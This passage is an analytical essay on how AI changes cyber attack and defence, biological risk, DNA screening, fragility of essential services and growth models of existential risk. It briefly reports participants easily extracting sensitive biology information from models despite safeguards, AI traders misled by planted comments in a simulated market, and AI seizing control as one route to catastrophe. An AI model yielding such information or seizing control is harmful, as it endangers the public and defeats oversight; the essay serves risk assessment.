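The best public test of automated defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched for and repaired flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together they found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task, far less than a human specialist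 would charge for days of work. A task could involve several flaws or none, so this figure is not the cost per flaw.

Defenders have since gained access to much stronger models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, some decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic kept the model from the public but let selected technology companies use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. According to Epoch AI, the programme was worth more than $100 million. AISI's tests make Anthropic's claim about the model's ability more credible, but finding flaws protects users only once someone fixes them.

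Epoch AI also reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence that nothing changed, because a launch could increase ordinary break-ins for months without any single disaster.

In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview got further the more tokens it used. The programmer Drew Breunig concluded, as Willison (2026) summarises it, that defenders must now spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. This would favour rich organisations, but a program that rarely changes may run out of flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and defenders can share the cost of searching. One search of a common piece of open-source code can protect everyone who installs the repair, while an attacker usually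 has to pay again for each network.

### Between the repair and the hospital

Before the discovery of a flaw makes anyone safer, people have to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, release it, and persuade the owners of every affected computer to install it. AI has made it much easier to find flaws and draft repairs, so work can pile up at the remaining steps, as it did in code review.

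Volunteer-run projects often get stuck at the first of these steps. Curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. By mid-2025 only about 5 per cent of the reports it received described real flaws, and many of the rest were plausible nonsense written by AI. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026. Better models can produce better reports, but a large number of correct reports would also overwhelm a few volunteers unless each came with a tested fix.

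In larger organisations, the delay comes from installing repairs. The American telecoms company Verizon reported in its 2025 study of break-ins that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the known flaws it tracked in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls, and that the median time to do so was 32 days. The PaperCut attacker launched the main campaign five days after the repair came out, so an organisation that took 32 days would have been exposed for another 27 days after that. In some of the networks they took over completely, the agents used Windows flaws that had been public since 2021.

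Releasing a security patch can increase the danger for those who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. When that took experts weeks, a slow organisation still had some time to install the patch. If AI does it in an afternoon, writing patches faster helps organisations that install them quickly but may not make the others any safer.

Hospitals were slow to install security updates long before AI. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Some of the affected scanners ran on old software that only their manufacturers could update. Utilities can be slow too, because updating the computers that control a turbine or a water pump may mean stopping the machine, and engineers may have to wait months for a planned shutdown.

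The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. A software company can do this, but a hospital with only one working medical scanner may have to choose between using a machine that criminals could attack and offering no scans. It can often reduce the risk by disconnecting the scanner from the internet and the rest of its network.

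### Are there more attacks than before?

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted growing evidence of AI use in real attacks, largely from AI companies' own security analyses. A company can see who misuses its own models, but it can't count the attacks that used another company's model or those that would have happened anyway. Its reports can therefore show that criminals use AI, but not that attacks have become more frequent.

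Government alerts have since added independent evidence that attackers use AI, but they still don't show how often. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies AI-assisted attackers had breached. Greig lists recent incidents at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but does not establish that AI played a part in each. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack.

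Investigators can also miss AI's involvement. Blackpoint Cyber learned so much about the PaperCut campaign because the attacker had left a folder open to the internet, and a more careful attacker would leave less evidence. But breached organisations may also overstate AI's role, since blaming a powerful AI may be less embarrassing than admitting they forgot to install an update.

Older trends make the effect of AI harder to isolate. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018–19 but five days in 2023, when AI agents could do very little hacking. Losses that Americans reported to the national Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, mostly through fraud. If either trend has continued into 2026, AI may have caused all, some or none of the further change.

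### Who is worse off?

I think the evidence shows that AI has shifted the advantage towards attackers, but mainly against organisations that are slow to install security updates and have nobody watching their networks at night. Schools, small councils, charities and many hospitals fit this description. They used to be protected partly because they were too numerous and too poor to be worth a skilled criminal's time, and campaigns like the one against PaperCut remove much of that protection. I base this on what attackers have been shown to do in hours with cheap models, because nobody has reliable counts of attacks.

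It is unclear whether AI makes large software companies and well-staffed banks more or less vulnerable. They may become safer, because they can search their own code with the best models, update quickly and respond to alarms, but no public test has yet set the newest models against a security team that does all of this. Many of them also depend on smaller suppliers, and the attack through the backup service shows how an intruder can use one company to reach thousands of others.

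None of the known attacks came close to causing damage from which a country couldn't recover. A more serious attack could disrupt many essential services at once, and attackers have already targeted critical infrastructure organisations.

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the leading ones. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind at hacking, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. Haigh puts it at 4 to 6 months and expects open models as capable as Astra during 2027. A bank can install many security fixes in 4 to 6 months, but a water company whose next planned shutdown is a year away may not install any in that time.

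## What has AI changed in biological risk and defence?

A new vaccine usually takes much longer to reach people than a security update takes to reach computers, because researchers have to test it on volunteers, factories have to make it, and nurses have to inject people one at a time. Meanwhile, the pathogen spreads. If each infected person infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round, 50 days later.

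Biology also slows attackers down. The PaperCut attacker's agents could retry a failed break-in, but someone growing cells may wait days to learn that the cells have died and still not know why.

Much biological knowledge is dual-use too. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon also goes into making a vaccine or an antidote.

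### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners with laboratory work.

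In a randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had access to an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' usual filters against dangerous requests removed. The others had only the internet. The tasks simulated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

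Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

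After seeing these results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI would succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Their clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it.

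Modest gains can multiply over several steps. If AI raised the chance of success from 40 to 56 per cent at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4 to 17.6 per cent. The pooled model doesn't show this effect. Its estimate for the chance of completing the whole core sequence was 1.3 times as high with AI as without it, again with an interval that includes no effect.

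The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about what a group with a trained biologist could do in two years. In some ways the participants' task was easier than an attacker's, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they also worked alone for at most 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home.

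### Better advice, and beginners who ignore it

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, which suggests that much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Biologists call such skill tacit knowledge, and many have seen the lack of it as the main barrier for amateurs. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found a second barrier, which was that the models had frequently given wrong advice, including about which materials to use. Models from 2026 do better on the same kind of question.

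The trial therefore probably understates the risk from current models. Beginners might still fail, though, because someone with correct instructions can still contaminate the cells. Only another trial in a physical laboratory could show how much of the failure came from bad advice and how much from a lack of practical skill.

AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer, where manual skill matters less. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

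Only ten people did most of these tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On one virology test, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22 per cent for experts and 28 per cent for beginners with AI, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent alone. Part of the gap exists because the beginners used older models. But beginners could probably gain a good deal just by learning when to trust the answers.

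### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic sorts its models by two levels of chemical and biological danger. *CB Threat Models* summarises the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as a CB-1 model.

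Anthropic has found it harder to judge whether its models have reached the higher threshold, CB-2. In June it decided that Mythos 5, its most powerful model at the time, had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to helping expert teams with moderate resources. It now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but on a plain reading the new test is harder to meet, so a model could seriously help a skilled team and still fall below the threshold.

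These findings come largely from Anthropic, which writes the thresholds, runs or commissions most of the tests, and decides what the results mean for a product it wants to sell. In an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a model's abilities might help an attacker, but outsiders then have to take much of the judgement on trust.

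A company that tests planning may also overestimate how much a model helps with practical laboratory work. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Anthropic's trials with beginners found notable uplift from Claude Opus 4 in acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to the stricter safeguards it gave that model. But Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial, where AI made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests measured different things and the laboratory trial could have missed a real effect.

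There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research on militants from Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, who used several chatbots for purposes including designing explosive devices. This shows that violent groups will ask AI for technical help, though they are much more familiar with explosives than with viruses as weapons.

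### Screening DNA orders

Participants in the laboratory trial received their DNA from the organisers. A real attacker might have to order it from a company, which can check who the customer is and use software to quickly compare the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens. The main weakness has been that companies could choose not to screen orders, and AI does not change that.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs that an approved screening system has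 authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal money. NTI, an American organisation that works against nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend it to every supplier. Rules in one country may also spread through trade, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this spread to achieve some of what a treaty would, and describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

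AI matters more for recognising what a DNA order would do, a task that AI has also made harder. Ordinary screening looks for sequences that resemble known dangers, but an AI design tool can produce a sequence that works the same way and looks different. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that existing software could miss redesigned toxins, and that an update then caught most of them. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, an American research organisation, thinks no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining restricted access and screening with ways to detect misuse, deter attackers and respond to an attack.

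### From the first sample to the last dose

The sooner doctors notice an outbreak, the fewer people they have to treat. Laboratories can sequence (read) the genetic material in sewage or nasal swabs and find a pathogen nobody was looking for. A single sample may contain millions of fragments, nearly all from harmless organisms, and AI can help pick out the suspicious ones. Radical Numerics, a start-up listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

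Delays in responding to an outbreak often come from steps other than analysis. A laboratory in Shanghai had the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 by 5 January 2020, but published it only on 11 January. To catch an outbreak early, a country needs people collecting samples in enough places and officials who act on a worrying result. An engineered pathogen that resembles nothing on file could be an exception, because identifying it might take longer than any other step.

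Vaccine design caused even less of the delay in that pandemic. Moderna settled on its design within two days of the genome's publication. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. If AI had cut the design time to two minutes, people would have got the vaccine about two days sooner. By the end of 2021, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine, because there were too few supplies and clinics.

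Designing a vaccine can still take years when nobody knows how to make a good one for the disease, and AI may remove that obstacle. AI could also shorten testing indirectly by choosing candidates that fail less often. But the quickest way to learn whether a drug works may be to have a trial ready. In June 2020, three months after it began, a large British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths among seriously ill COVID-19 patients.

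Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on early detection and faster countermeasures. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million between them, mostly as computing and access to their models. Computing and model access will help with design and analysis much more than with making and delivering doses. The lab also plans to prepare for emergencies with the medicines regulator, which is closer to where delays usually occur. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* mentions another £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures.

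### Does biology favour attackers?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that biology favours offence. There are good reasons to agree. One release can start an epidemic, while defenders have to protect people everywhere, and AI speeds up an attacker's planning more than a defender's manufacturing. If AI also enables more people to carry out an attack, defenders may have to cope with several outbreaks at once.

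Some defences work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. A good respirator filters out particles whether they carry influenza or a newly designed pathogen. Ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce the amount of virus in a room, whichever virus it is. It is harder for attackers to redesign a virus to pass through a filter than to escape a vaccine.

These measures don't have to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than

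1 − 1/R

of those infections. For R = 3 that is 67 per cent, and for R = 6 it is 83 per cent. Cleaner air and respirators that together prevented 70 per cent of infections would therefore stop the first outbreak but only slow the second. Slowing it would still give researchers more time to test a vaccine.

The reply has limits. Filters in offices do little to stop people infecting their families at home, and none of this equipment stops a disease that spreads through food or insects, or one that kills crops. A respirator protects someone only while they are wearing it, so it depends on early warning. Cleaning the air works even before anyone has noticed an attack.

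AI contributes little to either defence. Engineers already know how to make respirators and air filters, and the slow steps are paying for them, manufacturing enough and installing the filters in millions of buildings. In 2020 many hospitals ran short of masks within weeks. The claim that biology favours offence is probably right today, because few buildings have air clean enough to stop an epidemic. The claim that it always will is much less convincing, because governments could stockpile respirators for nurses, power station staff and delivery drivers years before an attack.

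## Does reliance on AI make essential services more fragile?

Power stations, hospitals and delivery firms can also fail without anyone attacking them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update to software that monitors computers for intruders. A mistake in the update made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had already stopped working, and people had to repair many of them one at a time.

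Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and Delta took five days to recover. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could check. Parametrix, which insures companies against such outages, estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers crashed, but they caused a lot of trouble because many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Each customer had sensibly bought good security software, but so many had bought the same software that a single mistake in it affected them all at once.

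AI could make outages like this more likely, though it didn't cause this one. As AI finds software flaws faster, companies have to install more updates. The Bank of England warned in July 2026 that frequent updates can themselves cause disruption, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Companies that rush to install updates within hours may also test them less. They can limit the danger by updating a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

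### Two AI systems, one supplier

If the AI model a company depends on fails, switching to a competitor's may not help, because both can rely on the same infrastructure provider. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many people at the same time because both relied on Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. A database change had doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's machine-learning system for telling human visitors from automated ones. The software that read the file crashed because the file was too big. Full recovery took nearly six hours.

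Such shared suppliers are easy to miss. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, describes how carmakers bought metallic paint from several suppliers to spread their risk. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, they discovered that all of these suppliers bought their pigment from it.

AI services have failed for other reasons too. In June 2025 a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from their network, and people had trouble using ChatGPT for much of a day. Most of them could wait or do the work themselves, but a hospital that had replaced the relevant staff with AI would be unable to do either.

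### Mistakes that don't cancel out

Using models from different companies protects essential services less if the models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Guessing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had made them.

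Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is tempting, people will choose it too, so agreeing more often than random guessing would predict is weak evidence that models are alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how alike models seem depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers choose.

The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. A surprising outcome makes even excellent forecasters who work separately err in the same direction, so a comparison with human forecasters would show how much of the correlation is specific to AI.

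Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, work out what such correlation does to a group of AI traders. They look at the part of each trade that the gap between an asset's price and its true value doesn't explain. If this part has variance σ² for each trader, and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of the average over N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

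Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In a test of seven models, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the second term was about 0.010. Averaging eight models would cut the variance to about 0.003 if they were independent, but only to about 0.011 with the measured correlation. The correlation was higher between more capable models, although seven models are too few to establish a trend.

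Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market with others who traded at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. But when every AI trader received the same eight comments claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. A real market might do better, because the comments also told the traders to act on the lower value and the simulation had no human traders to profit from the mistake. The result still shows that similarity among AI traders can make prices more accurate when their information is good and less accurate when it is bad.

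The Bank of England is simulating "herding", in which AI agents all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advances in AI are tying financial firms together through common technologies and providers. The Bank will also include advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether firms can keep operating through a disruption. That test concentrates on cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), so firms could pass it and still all run trading agents that make the same mistake.

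### Perrow's normal accidents

A failure in one system can trigger a failure in another, even if the two share no supplier and make different mistakes. The American sociologist Charles Perrow explained how in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the reactor's main water pumps stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply.

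Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the operators didn't expect and can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so fast, or with so little slack, that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead people.

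Spain's electricity grid failed in a similar way on 28 April 2025. When the voltage rose too high, generators disconnected automatically to prevent damage. This pushed the voltage even higher, so more generators disconnected. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within about half a minute, too quickly for any operator to diagnose the problem.

Critics of Perrow point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have good safety records because their staff train constantly and report small errors. This is a strong objection to his claim that accidents in such systems are inevitable. These examples are less reassuring about AI agents, because companies have used them for only a few years and they may react to each other too quickly for trained staff to help.

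When American share prices collapsed on 6 May 2010, trading programs were rapidly buying from and selling to each other. An automatic five-second pause in one important market stopped the fall there, and most prices recovered within the hour. AI agents could create similar spirals where no such pause exists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats this risk as separate from the danger of a shared supplier, since two banks' agents could cause problems by dealing with each other even if each worked well alone.

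Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says that having a person approve every action an AI agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), experts suggest that supervisors should ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents, as well as whether each firm uses them safely. They recommend simulating crises over trying to forecast exactly what will go wrong.

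### When people have to take over

On 28 August 2023 the software that handles flight plans for British airspace received one it could not process, because two places on the route had the same name. It shut down to avoid passing unsafe information to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within 20 seconds. Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, far too few for a busy holiday. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

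A manual fallback therefore has to be large enough as well as available. It can also disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Manheim gives the example of a dairy farm that used to record its supplies and orders on paper. If the remote service that replaced the paper records fails, the farmer may not know what feed is in stock or what to order. Old equipment is scrapped, workers who knew the old methods retire, and those who remain may lose skills they no longer practise.

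Better reliability can speed this up. Staff stay used to working without a system that fails every month, and managers keep paying for the fallback. If the system fails only once in 15 years, the fallback looks like a waste of money, and by the next failure there may be nobody who has ever used it. Manheim argues that moderate investment in reliability can increase the danger by allowing systems to grow more complex between failures.

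### Services that AI makes sturdier

AI can also prevent failures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using an AI model in its daily forecasts in February 2025. On some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, it was up to 20 per cent better than the centre's conventional model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. Better forecasts of a cyclone's path give people more time to leave.

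The centre kept the conventional model running, and a 2025 comparison supports doing so. It found that a conventional model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models did. AI models learn from past weather, so they have the most trouble forecasting conditions that have never occurred.

Great Britain's electricity system operator reported in 2019 that machine learning had improved its forecasts of solar power by about a third. It still had engineers in the control room and spare power stations on standby, so a bad forecast would not necessarily cause a blackout. But with better forecasts, an operator may be tempted to keep less power in reserve. Suppose the usual forecasting error falls from 300 megawatts to 200, and the operator cuts its reserve from 900 to 600. Forecasts would be more accurate on ordinary days, but the reserve would no longer cover a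 freak storm that caused an error of 800 megawatts.

In hospitals, AI can warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before staff notice it. In a study of five American hospitals, patients were about 19 per cent less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the AI's warning within three hours. The study was not randomised, so the clinicians who responded faster may also have given better care in other ways. Another sepsis model, used by hundreds of hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases when researchers in Michigan checked it in 2021. Doctors and nurses were still looking for sepsis themselves, so they could catch cases the model missed.

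AI made these services less fragile by adding a second source of information. If the weather centre switched off its conventional model or hospitals relied on the warnings alone, the same software would create a new point of failure.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Bostrom worried that a single invention could destroy civilisation. Manheim suggests that many individually harmless inventions could also do so, because each makes civilisation depend on more things that can break. His fragile world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

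If a system needs every one of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

A farm that needs 100 things, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, has about a 9.5 per cent chance of losing at least one of them that year. If it has two independent suppliers for each, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. If all 200 suppliers also rely on the same AI service, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the farm's risk is about 0.11 per cent, still much lower than with single suppliers. But if the service failed, every farm that depends on it would fail in the same year, so they could not borrow from one another.

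Manheim thinks fragility will end in collapse only if societies cannot go back to simpler systems, failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and each failure either sets off others or strikes many systems at once. He also assumes that companies will keep choosing efficiency over spare capacity in at least one critical system. They have a reason to do this because a company that fails loses at most its own business, while its customers and neighbours bear the rest of the damage.

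The best evidence against the hypothesis is that societies have become far more interconnected over the past two centuries and mostly better at surviving shocks. Railways spread some failures, but they also carried grain to hungry regions. Manheim concedes that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. Collapse therefore looks more like a result of failing to pay for spare capacity than an inevitable result of technology.

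### Several moderate harms at once

AI might also contribute to a catastrophe without causing one enormous failure. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause several separate harms that make each other much worse and together permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first and that change is slow enough for people to follow.

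The main mechanism Bales describes is that one harm weakens society's ability to deal with the next. Suppose a hospital has 100 spare beds. A computer failure elsewhere sends it 60 extra patients, and an outbreak of disease sends it 70. It can cope with either, but if both happen in the same week, 30 people have no bed. His example is COVID-19, which left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. He adds that unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, that rich people could shield themselves and so have less reason to act, and that disinformation could prevent agreement on what to do.

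Harms will quite plausibly interact in this way, but the argument that this would lead to catastrophe is much weaker. Bales deliberately concentrates on cases where the harms outweigh the benefits, and he claims only that the danger deserves more study. He also acknowledges that some interactions help, because a dramatic accident may persuade governments to regulate AI before something worse happens. His routes to permanent catastrophe mainly involve extreme concentration of power, people handing control to AI, or AI seizing it. Overloaded hospitals would make these easier but would not cause them alone.

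Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not establish the others. The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that a fault can spread around the world in an hour. To threaten civilisation, a fault would also have to stop electricity, water or food supplies in most of the world for longer than people's stocks last. Repairs would have to fail too, and no large region could remain able to help.

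None of these further conditions held in Spain and Portugal. Engineers restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, and nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning. A similar failure would be much harder to repair if it also hit neighbouring countries, or if the restart plan relied on an AI service that needed power from that grid.

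## Does faster progress shorten the danger or outrun society's response?

If a power company needs five years to build a backup for its control systems, slower progress in AI gives it a better chance of finishing in time. But slower progress also means living longer with today's dangers, such as nuclear weapons, before anyone finds better protection from them. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, argue that this longer exposure usually matters more. If they are right, people who worry about civilisation's survival should generally want technology to advance faster.

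### Fewer years in the dangerous stages

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In their simplest model, it depends only on how advanced technology is. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, and

chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk).

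Suppose technology passes through three stages of 20 years each, with yearly hazards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent, and poses no hazard afterwards. The cumulative hazard is 0.14, so the chance of survival is 87 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts ten years, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.07 and the chance of survival rises to 93 per cent. People in year 15 might well think that speed had made things worse, because their yearly hazard would be 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1.

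Stopping progress would be no safer in the long run. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of one within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent, and one would almost certainly happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

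This argument works only if technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may bring it sooner.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The fuller model gives a reason to expect that the danger will fall. Its hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1.

A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people can consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for disease surveillance or banning a dangerous production method. α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it, and δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard.

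If α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles when technology doubles and people consume everything it allows. If they instead keep consuming the old amount and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to one half and the hazard becomes 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of what it was. As long as β is larger than α, a society can use growth to become safer without consuming less than before.

Whether people choose to do this depends on how much they value extra consumption, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and when γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. If γ is above 1, rich people gain little from buying more but have good lives to lose, so they become more willing to pay for safety. The hazard then rises at first and later falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve,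 after a similar pattern proposed for pollution. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly, if at all, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

There is some evidence that richer societies care more about safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research on alternative energy. But people who pay for medical treatment get most of the benefit themselves, while a country that pays to prevent a pandemic shares the benefit with everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation.

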